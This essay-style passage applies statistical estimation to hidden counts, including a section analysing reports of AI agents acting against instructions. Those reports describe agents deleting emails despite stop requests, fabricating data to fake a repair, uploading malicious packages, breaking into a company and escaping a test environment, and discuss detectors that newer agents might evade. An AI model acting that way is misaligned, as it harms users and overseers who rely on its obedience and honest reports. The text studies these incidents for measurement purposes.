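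Silverman fitted a log-linear model, adding links between pairs of lists one at a time until another link would not improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity. The final model had six of the ten possible links and gave a total of about 11,300 potential victims, with a 95% interval from 9,918 to 13,046. The published range of 10,000 to 13,000 implied that the authorities knew of 20% to 30% of potential victims. He called the findings tentative and warned that missed matches between records might have made the total slightly too high. The estimate nonetheless became part of the government strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015, and *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) presented it to a wider audience.

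Whitehead and colleagues attacked the estimate in 2019, in *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Vincent and colleagues published two replies in 2020, with a response from the critics in between. The two sides disagreed about whether the assumptions were sound, whether small changes in the data or method would change the answer, and how accurate the estimates were. Binette and Steorts point out that epidemiologists had nearly the same argument two decades earlier. In 1827, Quetelet recommended a version of the method for estimating populations, but he abandoned it after an official named de Keverberg questioned its assumptions.

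The critics had a strong case that the estimate was sensitive to modelling choices. Binette and Steorts reanalysed the British data with a newer version of Silverman's approach, in which the analyst sets a threshold for how much evidence a link needs before it enters the model. One published setting gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000, and a very slightly stricter threshold gave 10,000 to 30,000. Silverman later acknowledged in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a few of the models he could have used lead to noticeably different totals, and that someone using another procedure might choose one of them. An earlier version, *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), notes that researchers counting animals can design their surveys to be independent, whereas those studying human rights abuses have to use whatever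 lists exist.

Accuracy is harder to judge, since nobody knows the true number of victims. Binette and Steorts partly solved this by treating a known total, the 94 people on the local-authority list, as unknown. They then estimated it from the 40 who were also on at least one other list, using the overlaps among those other lists. They repeated this with other lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia, for a total of 11 tests. Excluding one extreme case, the intervals from the newer version of Silverman's approach contained the true total 90% of the time, and its median estimate was about 14% too low. For the worst of the four methods, the figures were 60% and about 39%.

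This is better than the critics might have expected, but the test leaves out the people who matter most, those who were on no list. Someone locked in a house, whom no organisation ever meets, may differ from everyone in the test.

### A test where the true number was known

A stronger test used the activity logs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling other software. These logs can lose records when a connection fails. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) asked whether the overlap between incomplete logs could be used to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. A separate ledger counted every action, so Theodoro could compare each estimate with the true number.

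Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and kept three records of each. Two were ordinary logs, one made by the program that issued the actions and one by the system that received them. The third was the end state, meaning what had changed in the data by the time the session finished. It didn't depend on the logging software, but it didn't show changes that a later action overwrote or undid. In the main condition, Theodoro shut down the connections for both logs at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three records.

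The method treated the two logs as a single list and compared them with the end state. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, and the median error was about four actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because of timing problems apparently caused by the laptop sleeping or running low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 of 300, just under the 90% target set in advance. That is probably too harsh, because 20 of them left complete records, and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those. A more serious limitation is that the runs reused the same sessions on a single test system, so they aren't 277 independent trials.

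Without the end state, the interval from the two logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. Both logs had stopped at the same time, so actions missing from one tended to be missing from the other. The actions they did record overlapped heavily, which made the logs look almost complete.

In earlier experiments, Theodoro started with complete records and deleted some of them, which made it possible to break one assumption at a time:

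| Problem in the simulated logs | Intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| None, with records lost one by one and matched exactly | 95% |
| Records matched by what the action did, office tasks | 89% |
| Records matched by what the action did, infrastructure tasks | 40% |
| Records lost in blocks of 12 | 56% |
| 20% more loss among actions that the end state can't show | 19% |
| 5% of records duplicated in all three logs | 9% |

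The fifth row is the most worrying. The method failed about four times in five when actions that were harder to see in the end state were also slightly more likely to be missing from the logs. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst couldn't have spotted the failure from the results. Theodoro found that wider intervals could fix the problem of losses in blocks, at least in these simulations. For the other problems, the analyst has to know how the records came about, since the error isn't visible in the estimate.

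### From a total to a trend

For a trend, the main attraction of capture-recapture is that it can separate a rise in events from a rise in recording. Here are two years of an invented pair of incident lists, with two alternative versions of the second year:

| | Year one | Year two | Year two, more shared sources | Year two, half the matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
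| List B | 250 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| On both lists | 25 | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Distinct recorded events | 425 | 640 | 580 | 670 |
| Estimated total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

From year one to year two, the number of distinct recorded events rises by 51%, but the estimated total stays at 2,000. List A's capture probability rises from 10% to 15% and list B's from 12.5% to 20%. If the assumptions hold, better recording explains the whole increase in recorded events.

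Chance alone still leaves a wide margin. The usual approximation for the standard error of Chapman's estimate is

√[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

Chapman's estimates are 1,939 for year one and 1,978 for year two, with standard errors of 330 and 207. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 31% to a rise of about 51%. So even with perfect matching and independent lists, these data can't quite rule out that events rose as fast as the records did, because an overlap of 25 is too small.

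The last two columns of the table show what happens when an assumption fails. If both lists come to rely on the same sources and the overlap doubles to 120, the estimate halves. If the lists are independent but the analyst finds only half the matches, the estimate doubles. A single formula covers both errors. Let d be the true overlap divided by the overlap that independent lists would have, and let r be the share of true matches that the analyst finds. Then, apart from chance,

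estimated total = true total / (d × r)

If d is 2 and r is one half, the errors happen to cancel and the estimate is correct. If d and r are the same in both years, the estimated growth is correct even though both totals are wrong. Capture-recapture therefore assumes that the links between lists and the quality of the matching stay constant, instead of assuming a constant capture probability. That may be easier to defend when the people who keep the lists work the same way from year to year. It would be hard to defend for AI incidents, because new software has changed how people collect and match them.

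### Overlap between AI databases

No one seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. Theodoro cites earlier uses of the method on AI systems, such as estimating how complete a security audit was or how many labels in a dataset were wrong, but none concerns incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues use the public databases only to set a lower bound on harm.

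The databases seem well suited to the method. Besides the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, there is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). In May 2024 it had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

But these lists aren't independent. All of them rely mainly on news reports, so a harm that no journalist covers is likely to be missing from every one. Some incidents also pass from one list to another. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. In year one of the example above, if 25 events found only in list A had been added to list B, B would have grown to 275 events and the overlap to 50, reducing the estimate from 2,000 to 1,100.

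Incidents also differ in their chance of being recorded, because the press favours sudden, public harms. Estimating each kind of harm separately would help, though the databases might share very few incidents of each kind. Harms with no chance of press coverage would still be left out. An estimate from these databases would therefore be closer to the number of incidents the press might have reported than to the number that happened.

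Differences in definition have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. AIAAIC includes controversies such as scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene think wouldn't count as incidents under the OECD's definition. If two lists shared 1,000 events and each also had 500 that the other would never accept, the formula would give about 2,250 instead of 2,000. An analyst would first need to remove the events that only one list could include.

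Matching the remaining entries is difficult too. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database have only six data fields in common, including the title, description and date. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the most ambitious attempt so far in *Whose Risks Count?*, combining these two databases with the OECD monitor. They first joined records that had the same article address or AI Incident Database number. They then grouped other records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and had a language model decide which ones described the same incident. This produced 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone.

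That 9,001 corresponds to the 425 or 640 distinct events in the example, not to the estimated total. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted a clean collection of incidents, so they told the model to keep records apart when a match was uncertain, because a false match erases an incident while a missed match only leaves a duplicate. This makes sense for their purpose, but in a capture-recapture estimate each missed match would raise the total. The 45-day window could also miss matches when one database dates an entry to the original harm and another to a lawsuit a year later. Matching by article address works best when two databases used the same article, so it most easily finds matches that come from shared sources.

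These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. People could measure the matching error by checking a random sample of entries from one database against the whole of another. Dependence is harder to measure because all three lists rely on the press, so adding the third list helps much less than list C did in the earlier example.

Even a sound estimate of the number of incidents would not show how many people they harmed. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a model that could help. It groups incidents into strata and records the size of each incident alongside which reporting systems included it. An AI version could record the number of victims in the same way. It would need to account for larger incidents being more likely to appear on each list, or it would overestimate the number of victims per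 missing incident.

### Company filings as a second list

Theodoro's result suggests looking for a list that doesn't depend on the press. Filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, could provide one. Listed companies write these filings themselves, must submit them regularly and can be liable for misleading statements.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in company filings. Of 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026, 307 involved a US-listed company. For each of these, they searched the company's filings for the 12 months after the incident. Only four incidents (1.3%) were identifiable. For another three, the companies disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. The filings for 278 of the 307 contained general warnings about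 AI risks.

This gives n₁ = 307 and m = 4, but no n₂. Chincholikar and Chawla began with the database and looked for its incidents in the filings, so they didn't count incidents that companies disclosed but the database lacked. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the database misses most incidents. If companies had disclosed only those four, the formula would give 307 × 4 / 4 = 307, and the database would look complete.

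Suppose instead that a full search of the filings found 40 incidents. The two-list formula would give a total of 3,070 incidents, and Chapman's correction would lower that to about 2,520. But the 95% interval for the share of incidents in the filings is 0.4% to 3.3%, which would put the total between about 1,200 and 10,000. With a range that wide, comparing two estimates made a year apart would show almost nothing about a trend.

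Filings also aren't as independent of the press as they seem. Companies disclose what might matter to investors, and the incidents they disclosed mostly had large financial effects or led to formal legal action. An incident at the property company Zillow had a reported impact of about $304 million, and one at General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise had a reported impact of about $478 million. Events that cost this much also attract journalists, so the two lists would overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate would be too low.

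Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with more data. They compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). Their work could also help estimate the missing n₂, because they labelled whether each passage about an AI risk described a possible harm, a harm elsewhere or one the company had experienced itself. Counting the events described in the last group would show how many incidents companies disclosed, including any that the databases lack. But they collected filings only from companies with at least one incident in the databases. A fair count would need a sample of companies chosen independently of the databases.

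Driverless-car crashes may offer a better pair of lists. Companies report them to NHTSA, and police separately record some of them, usually with a date, place and vehicle that make matching fairly easy. The lists would still not be independent, because a serious crash is more likely to appear on both, so an analyst would have to make separate estimates for minor and severe crashes. The analyst would also have to apply the same definition of a crash to both lists.

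## Reports of AI agents acting against instructions, 2025–2026

When an AI agent deletes its user's files or keeps going after being told to stop, newspapers and company filings rarely report it, but the user may complain on X, often with a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such posts to build a new kind of incident count in *Scheming in the wild*. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and the British government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

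The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of their study, which began on 12 October 2025, and 319 in the last month, which ended on 12 March 2026. They also tried to separate this rise from the growth in discussion of AI, which few people who keep incident lists have done.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

AI researchers use "scheming" to mean that a system covertly pursues goals its user or developer doesn't share. The study counts a broader set of cases, in which an AI system acted against someone's wishes, hid what it was doing, or both. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent kept saying that it had fixed a fault, then made up data to make the repair seem to work.

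| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts with credible evidence | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

The search matched posts that mentioned AI, used a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, then discarded about 95% of the matches. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt, and to assume an ordinary error unless scheming was more likely. The count included posts that scored 5 or more.

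Software then merged posts about the same event, which mattered a great deal because the email deletion alone accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts, and this seems to have introduced a few mistakes. They split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although by their own description two concerned the same deleted database, two concerned the same erased code, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' failures. The deleted database also appears to be the one Fortune covered in July 2025, before the study period began. Errors like these are too few to create the trend, but they show that an event may have happened earlier than the date of the post suggests.

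### A language model as judge

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models each scored the same 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two sets of scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Agreement between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent when it scored the same posts again.

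The model did about as well as another person would, so its result doesn't show that it judges better than a person. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is easier to agree with than either expert alone because averaging smooths out each one's quirks. If the experts' errors are independent, a third expert of the same quality would reach about 0.76 with that average, which is close to the model's result.

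The test doesn't show how often Opus accepts posts that aren't credible. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas only about one in 205 of the posts Opus scored in the study counted as credible. If Opus wrongly accepted one in every 1,000 of the others, it would add about 180 posts, a fifth of the total. A test with 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. But such mistakes would probably make the rise in incidents look smaller, because they would grow with the number of posts scored, which rose much more slowly than the number of incidents.

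The count is also sensitive to the cut-off, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. A model that was one point stricter would have left only 182. This doesn't distort the study's own trend much, because the same model scored every month's posts, but changing models partway through a longer series could distort it badly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test that compared how eight models and experts classified reports from the AI Incident Database. Anyone who switches models after such a test will need a bridging factor to make the old and new counts comparable.

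### Dividing by discussion

The fivefold rise could reflect people talking more about misbehaving AI. To check this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the incidents with two measures of discussion on X: the number of posts that passed the first screen, and the number that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction.

| | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
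| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Both periods last 32 days. Incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first period, 3.6 a day in the 88 days between the two (314 incidents in total), and 10.0 a day in the last period, so most of the rise came late.

Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in discussion gives the adjusted rise:

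(319 / 65) / (53,449 / 31,159) = 2.9

(319 / 65) / (192,479 / 151,683) = 3.9

The published figures are slightly different. The researchers give both 3 and 2.94 for the first adjustment, and both 4.2 and 3.51 for the second. The 3 and the 4.2 come from dividing rounded percentages, such as 0.17% by 0.04%. The 2.94 probably comes from averaging the daily ratios, which gives quiet days as much weight as busy ones. The 3.51 corresponds to negative posts growing by a factor of 1.39, but the totals give 1.27. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion that incidents grew much faster than discussion.

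The researchers also fitted a model to the daily counts:

log(expected incidents on day t) = a + βt + γ₁ log(screened posts) + γ₂ log(negative posts)

Adding the two discussion terms lowered β from 0.013 to 0.008, or from about 47% growth a month to about 27%. Over the 120 days between the midpoints of the two periods, growth of 27% a month produces a 2.6-fold rise, close to the 2.9 from the simple division. The trend was still statistically significant after the researchers allowed for unusually uneven daily counts (p = 0.006), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show whether the agents or the people posting about them had changed.

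### What the adjustment leaves out

Dividing the number of reports by the amount of online discussion of AI corrects for a general rise in attention, as the OECD's share of AI news does, but not for growth in the use of agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released more capable agentic models over the following months. Someone who moves from asking a chatbot for recipes to letting an agent work on their files for hours may post about AI as often as before, but has far more chances to see an agent misbehave.

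Posting habits may also have changed. The first measure of discussion includes only posts with an image or a link to a chat, so a general rise in posting images would largely cancel out, but a shift towards better evidence would not. If someone who used to illustrate a complaint with a joke image now attaches the agent's full transcript, the number of posts stays the same, but the complaint becomes credible enough to count as an incident.

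The incident count also depends on who posts on X. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers using AI at work posted most of the incidents found in 2026. Developers are more likely than most people to run agents, notice when one disobeys and have a record of it. If they made up more of the AI discussion on X, reported incidents would rise faster than posts.

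The scoring could also drift even if the scoring model and its instructions stayed the same. Opus had to judge whether ordinary error was a likelier explanation than scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect ordinary explanations to become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as agents become more capable. The same deleted folder might therefore score 4 when a weak agent deletes it and 5 when a strong one does.

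If agent use doubled and users became 43% more likely to post clear evidence, the count would rise 2.9-fold, which is the whole adjusted rise, with no change in how often agents misbehave. Both changes seem plausible over four months with so many new products. The researchers accept that wider use or different reporting could explain the trend, and say their method can't reliably track agents' propensity to scheme.

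The adjustment can also remove too much, because incidents themselves generate discussion. In this invented example, the number of incidents triples and each one prompts ten posts, while other discussion stays the same:

| | Month one | Month two | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 | 3 times |
| Posts about those incidents | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
| Other posts on the subject | 4,000 | 4,000 | None |
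| All posts on the subject | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1.4 times |
| Incidents per 1,000 posts | 20 | 43 | 2.1 times |

Incidents really did triple, but the adjusted figure shows them only doubling.

This effect is probably modest in the study. Posts that passed the first screen rose by about 22,300 from the first period to the last, while incidents rose by 254, so each extra incident would have had to generate about 88 posts to account for all the extra discussion. The email deletion may have generated that many, but the next most discussed incident had only 11 credible posts. Even if incidents had generated all the extra discussion, the correct figure would be the unadjusted rise of 4.9. The correction for attention therefore matters less than the missing figures on agent use.

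### The record in July

The Centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. In late August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents for July, almost double June's total. But the study had already found 319 in the period to 12 March.

The exact figures appear in IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the Centre's announcement. Converting them to daily rates removes most of the contradiction:

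| Period | Days | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

The observatory found a record 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. July was slightly below that peak, so the headline gave the wrong period for the record. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the last two months as the highest so far, which can't be true of June.

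The new record also exceeds the previous one by too little to mean much. If the March peak covers 30 days too, it amounts to 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new one. For two independent Poisson counts of this size, the standard error of the difference is √(315 + 338), or about 26, so chance could easily produce the gap. July's near-doubling is much too large to be chance, but it started from a June daily rate of about half the March peak. The rise from the March peak to the new one was about 7% in five months.

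Different month boundaries alone could explain how 306 came after 319, but the method may still have changed. Journalists described the same source and much the same definition of an incident, but didn't report whether the observatory still used the same model and search terms. The original terms include product names such as OpenClaw and Codex, so a fixed list would miss some posts about newer products, but updating it would make later counts not directly comparable with earlier ones.

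Agent use very probably grew between March and August, so the small rise from peak to peak could equally mean that agents misbehaved less often per task or that users had stopped posting about things that no longer surprised them. Eastern Eye reports that a growing share of incidents fell into the higher severity classes. This may be a sign of worse behaviour, but the share would also grow if users got bored of posting about minor cases. Most of the incidents caused no significant harm, so the series is mainly a count of disobedience and deception. According to InternetUA, the observatory warned that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems openly.

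The OECD's incident monitor also recorded the announcement of the observatory's July total, in an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The rise in the observatory's count therefore added to the OECD's count, although the OECD's news sources would have missed most of the underlying incidents.

### When companies search their own logs

The observatory includes only incidents that users notice and post. AI companies can search their agents' logs, including those from training and testing, and in 2026 they began to publish some of what they found. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

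According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into far more episodes, numbering in the tens of thousands. Some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make models misbehave, and others happened in the real world. Axios's sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

Parekh describes the year's disclosures as a trickle that came to resemble a flood in September. Many of the events behind them were months old:

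| Event involving OpenAI's agents | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems, a software registry | May | September |
| More than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site | April–June | September |
| Break-in at the AI company Hugging Face | July | July, with more details in August |
| Agent left its closed test environment | 20 September | By 26 September |

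Linford (2026) reports in *Independent Researchers Trace OpenAI's Agents to a May Attack* that the RubyGems case came to light because independent researchers traced the packages to OpenAI's test agents. Parekh says the agents had caused a shutdown of the service, so its operators presumably knew something was wrong well before anyone publicly identified the cause. The July disclosure was also incomplete. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against the development of superhuman AI, point out in their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the public learned only in August how serious the Hugging Face break-in had been.

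The September disclosures included a backlog of episodes from spring and a new one that became public within a week. A chart by publication date would therefore show a surge in September even if the same number of episodes had occurred every month.

Sorting the cases by event date is better but still doesn't give a trend. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, but this doesn't establish that misbehaviour peaked then and has since declined. Investigators tend to start with the periods and systems they already suspect, and they may not have finished with later months. If a company kept fuller logs after the first scandal, earlier episodes will be harder to find. The number of recorded episodes also depends on testing, since a team that doubles its attempts to provoke misbehaviour will probably record more of it.

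Counts also depend on what is treated as one incident. The 16,000 requests to the United Nations site could count as one episode, one per agent involved, or 16,000. The tens of thousands of episodes in companies' logs and the 698 incidents on X are therefore not two estimates of the same thing. The much larger number in the logs suggests that public posts miss a great deal, but dividing one number by the other would not measure how much.

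### Running one detector over old and new logs

A company could turn its logs into a trend by choosing one detector, fixing its instructions and cut-off, and running it over a random sample of sessions from every month. A session here means one task given to an agent. In this invented example, a company improved its detector between January and July, then ran the July version over the January logs as well:

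| | January | July | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1 million | 4 million | 4 times |
| Episodes found with that month's detector | 100 | 2,400 | 24 times |
| Episodes found with the July detector | 500 | 2,400 | 4.8 times |
| Episodes per million sessions, July detector | 500 | 600 | 1.2 times |

The company's own records show a 24-fold rise, which is the product of a factor of five from better detection, a factor of four from more use, and a factor of only 1.2 from a higher rate of misbehaviour. Using the same detector throughout controls for changes in recording, as a fixed panel of reporters does. The session count measures how much the agents were used, which the study of X posts could not account for.

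The detector will make mistakes, and its accuracy may change even though its settings don't:

true rate = flags per session × share of flags that are correct / share of real episodes that it flags

A detector built from July's episodes may recognise misbehaviour by July's agents but miss older kinds, and so undercount January's incidents. An older detector may undercount July's, especially if newer agents hide their actions better. Running both detectors on both months' logs would show how much the choice of detector changes the counts. Staff should also check some of each month's flags by hand. To estimate how many episodes a detector misses, they could add staged ones to copies of the logs and see how many it finds.

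Analysts should also compare similar tasks and sessions of similar length, since an agent that works for five hours has more chances to misbehave than one that works for ten minutes. They should compare agents with similar access to files and accounts, and keep deliberate tests separate from ordinary use.

Reliably detecting a rise from 500 to 600 episodes per million sessions would take a sample of about 860,000 sessions from each month, according to the formula for comparing two survey waves. That would be an enormous sample for a survey, but a company with millions of sessions could analyze it with software.

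Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test. The observatory could apply its original search terms and Claude Opus 4.6 to posts from October 2025 onwards. This would keep the recording method constant, except that posts users had since deleted would be missing, but it couldn't correct for changes in what users notice and choose to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that only developers' internal monitoring data could show how far their count falls short. Parekh notes that Anthropic's report on its model Opus 5.5 discloses how often the model did things the company considered unusual or problematic. This is closer to a rate. Figures for earlier models, from the same detector and similar tasks, would show whether that rate is rising.

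## Chatbots and self-harm: separating harm from use

Only chatbot companies can search their users' conversations about suicide, so outsiders have to rely on the few figures the companies publish. Mengesha and colleagues used such figures to ask whether chatbots were handling these conversations worse or just having more of them.

### A question in four parts

Their method starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-harm, they considered conversations in which US users sought a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They therefore counted bad answers rather than injuries or deaths.

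The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the best evidence available:

1. a direct count from an authoritative source
2. a combination of indirect figures
3. a range from experts
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. It falls into one of four categories:

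| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

Total harm always rises in the escalating category and falls in the receding one. In the other two it can go either way.

If the evidence can't establish both trends, the question is unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues found that AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were unclassifiable. In the data they used, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knew how many attacks there had been. They reached the same result for deepfake investment scams and for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition.

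### From weekly users to bad answers

For self-harm they found no direct count of either harm or exposure, so they combined indirect figures. Here are the steps for December 2025:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users worldwide | 850 million |
| Those in the United States (18%) | 153 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots, if ChatGPT has about 63% of them | 243 million |
| Those who discuss suicide in a given week (0.15%) | 365,000 |
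| Such conversations in the month | 1.6 million |

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every chatbot and to every month of both years.

They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's test results too. They assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, and 8% from October, after an update to it. Adding up the months gives:

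| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Bad answers | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad answers per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The number of bad answers rose by two-thirds, while the chance of getting one fell by 44%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence.

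The annual totals don't show the sharp rise and fall in harm during 2025. If the number of users grew steadily between the published figures, chatbots gave about 270,000 bad answers in December 2024, 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 in December 2025. On these assumptions, monthly harm was about half as high at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, even though the total for the year was much higher. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

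### How the simulation weighs the outcomes

To allow for uncertainty, they simulated many possible values for each of the four estimates:

simulated value = estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u) / 1.96

Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and u is the analyst's uncertainty factor. With a factor of 2, 95% of the simulated values lie between half the estimate and double it. Mengesha and colleagues chose a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

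The 31.6% is the weight left over after the method offsets simulations where harm per conversation rises against those where it falls, not the share of simulations with an unclear result. In a repeat of the calculation with the rounded estimates, harm per conversation falls in 82.3% of simulations, rises in 13.6% and changes by less than about 5% in the other 4.1%. The method subtracts the 13.6 from the 82.3, which leaves about 69%, and splits that between mitigating and escalating in the same proportions, giving 59% and 10%. The remaining 31% becomes unclassifiable. Exposure rises in almost every simulation, so it hardly affects the weights.

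These weights depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. Raising the factor for harm from 2 to 3 would cut the weight for mitigating from 59% to 39%, while lowering the factor to 1.5 would raise the weight to 79%. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, which overstates the uncertainty in the rate. The estimate of bad answers is the number of conversations multiplied by a percentage, so an error in the number of conversations affects both harm and exposure and cancels out of the rate.

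For driverless cars, the same method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, because Mengesha and colleagues allowed a margin of only about 10% on the crash counts. That margin seems too narrow, since the reporting rules changed partway through the 2025 count, in June, to exempt many minor crashes.

### Changing one assumption at a time

OpenAI called the 0.15% an initial estimate and warned that small differences in measurement could change it substantially. The figure covers users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a narrower group than those who seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI's later updates haven't replaced it with a new share of users who discuss suicide. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)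 reported better test results.

The 0.15% share cancels out of the estimated fall in harm per conversation, because it appears in both the number of bad answers and the number of conversations. The trend in total harm would be different if the true share changed between the two years. If the share was 0.25% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, there would have been about 4 million bad answers in both years. If the 2024 share was 0.30%, bad answers would have fallen by 17%. The category would still be mitigating unless the 2024 share was at least 0.45%, because exposure would then not have risen.

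The estimate of 243 million weekly users is also doubtful, because it is close to the total number of American adults who use the internet, 249 million. The method probably counts people more than once when they use several chatbots. If using several became more common, the estimates would exaggerate the growth in exposure. Mengesha and colleagues also cite a survey in which the share of US adults using chatbots for health information doubled from 2024 to 2025. If conversations about suicide had doubled instead of tripling, bad answers would have risen by only 11%.

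The test results matter most for the verdict. OpenAI built its tests from difficult cases and says their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The true share of bad answers in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%, and the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. The trend would be unaffected if the tests exaggerated each ChatGPT version's error rate by the same proportion, but there are signs that they may not have.

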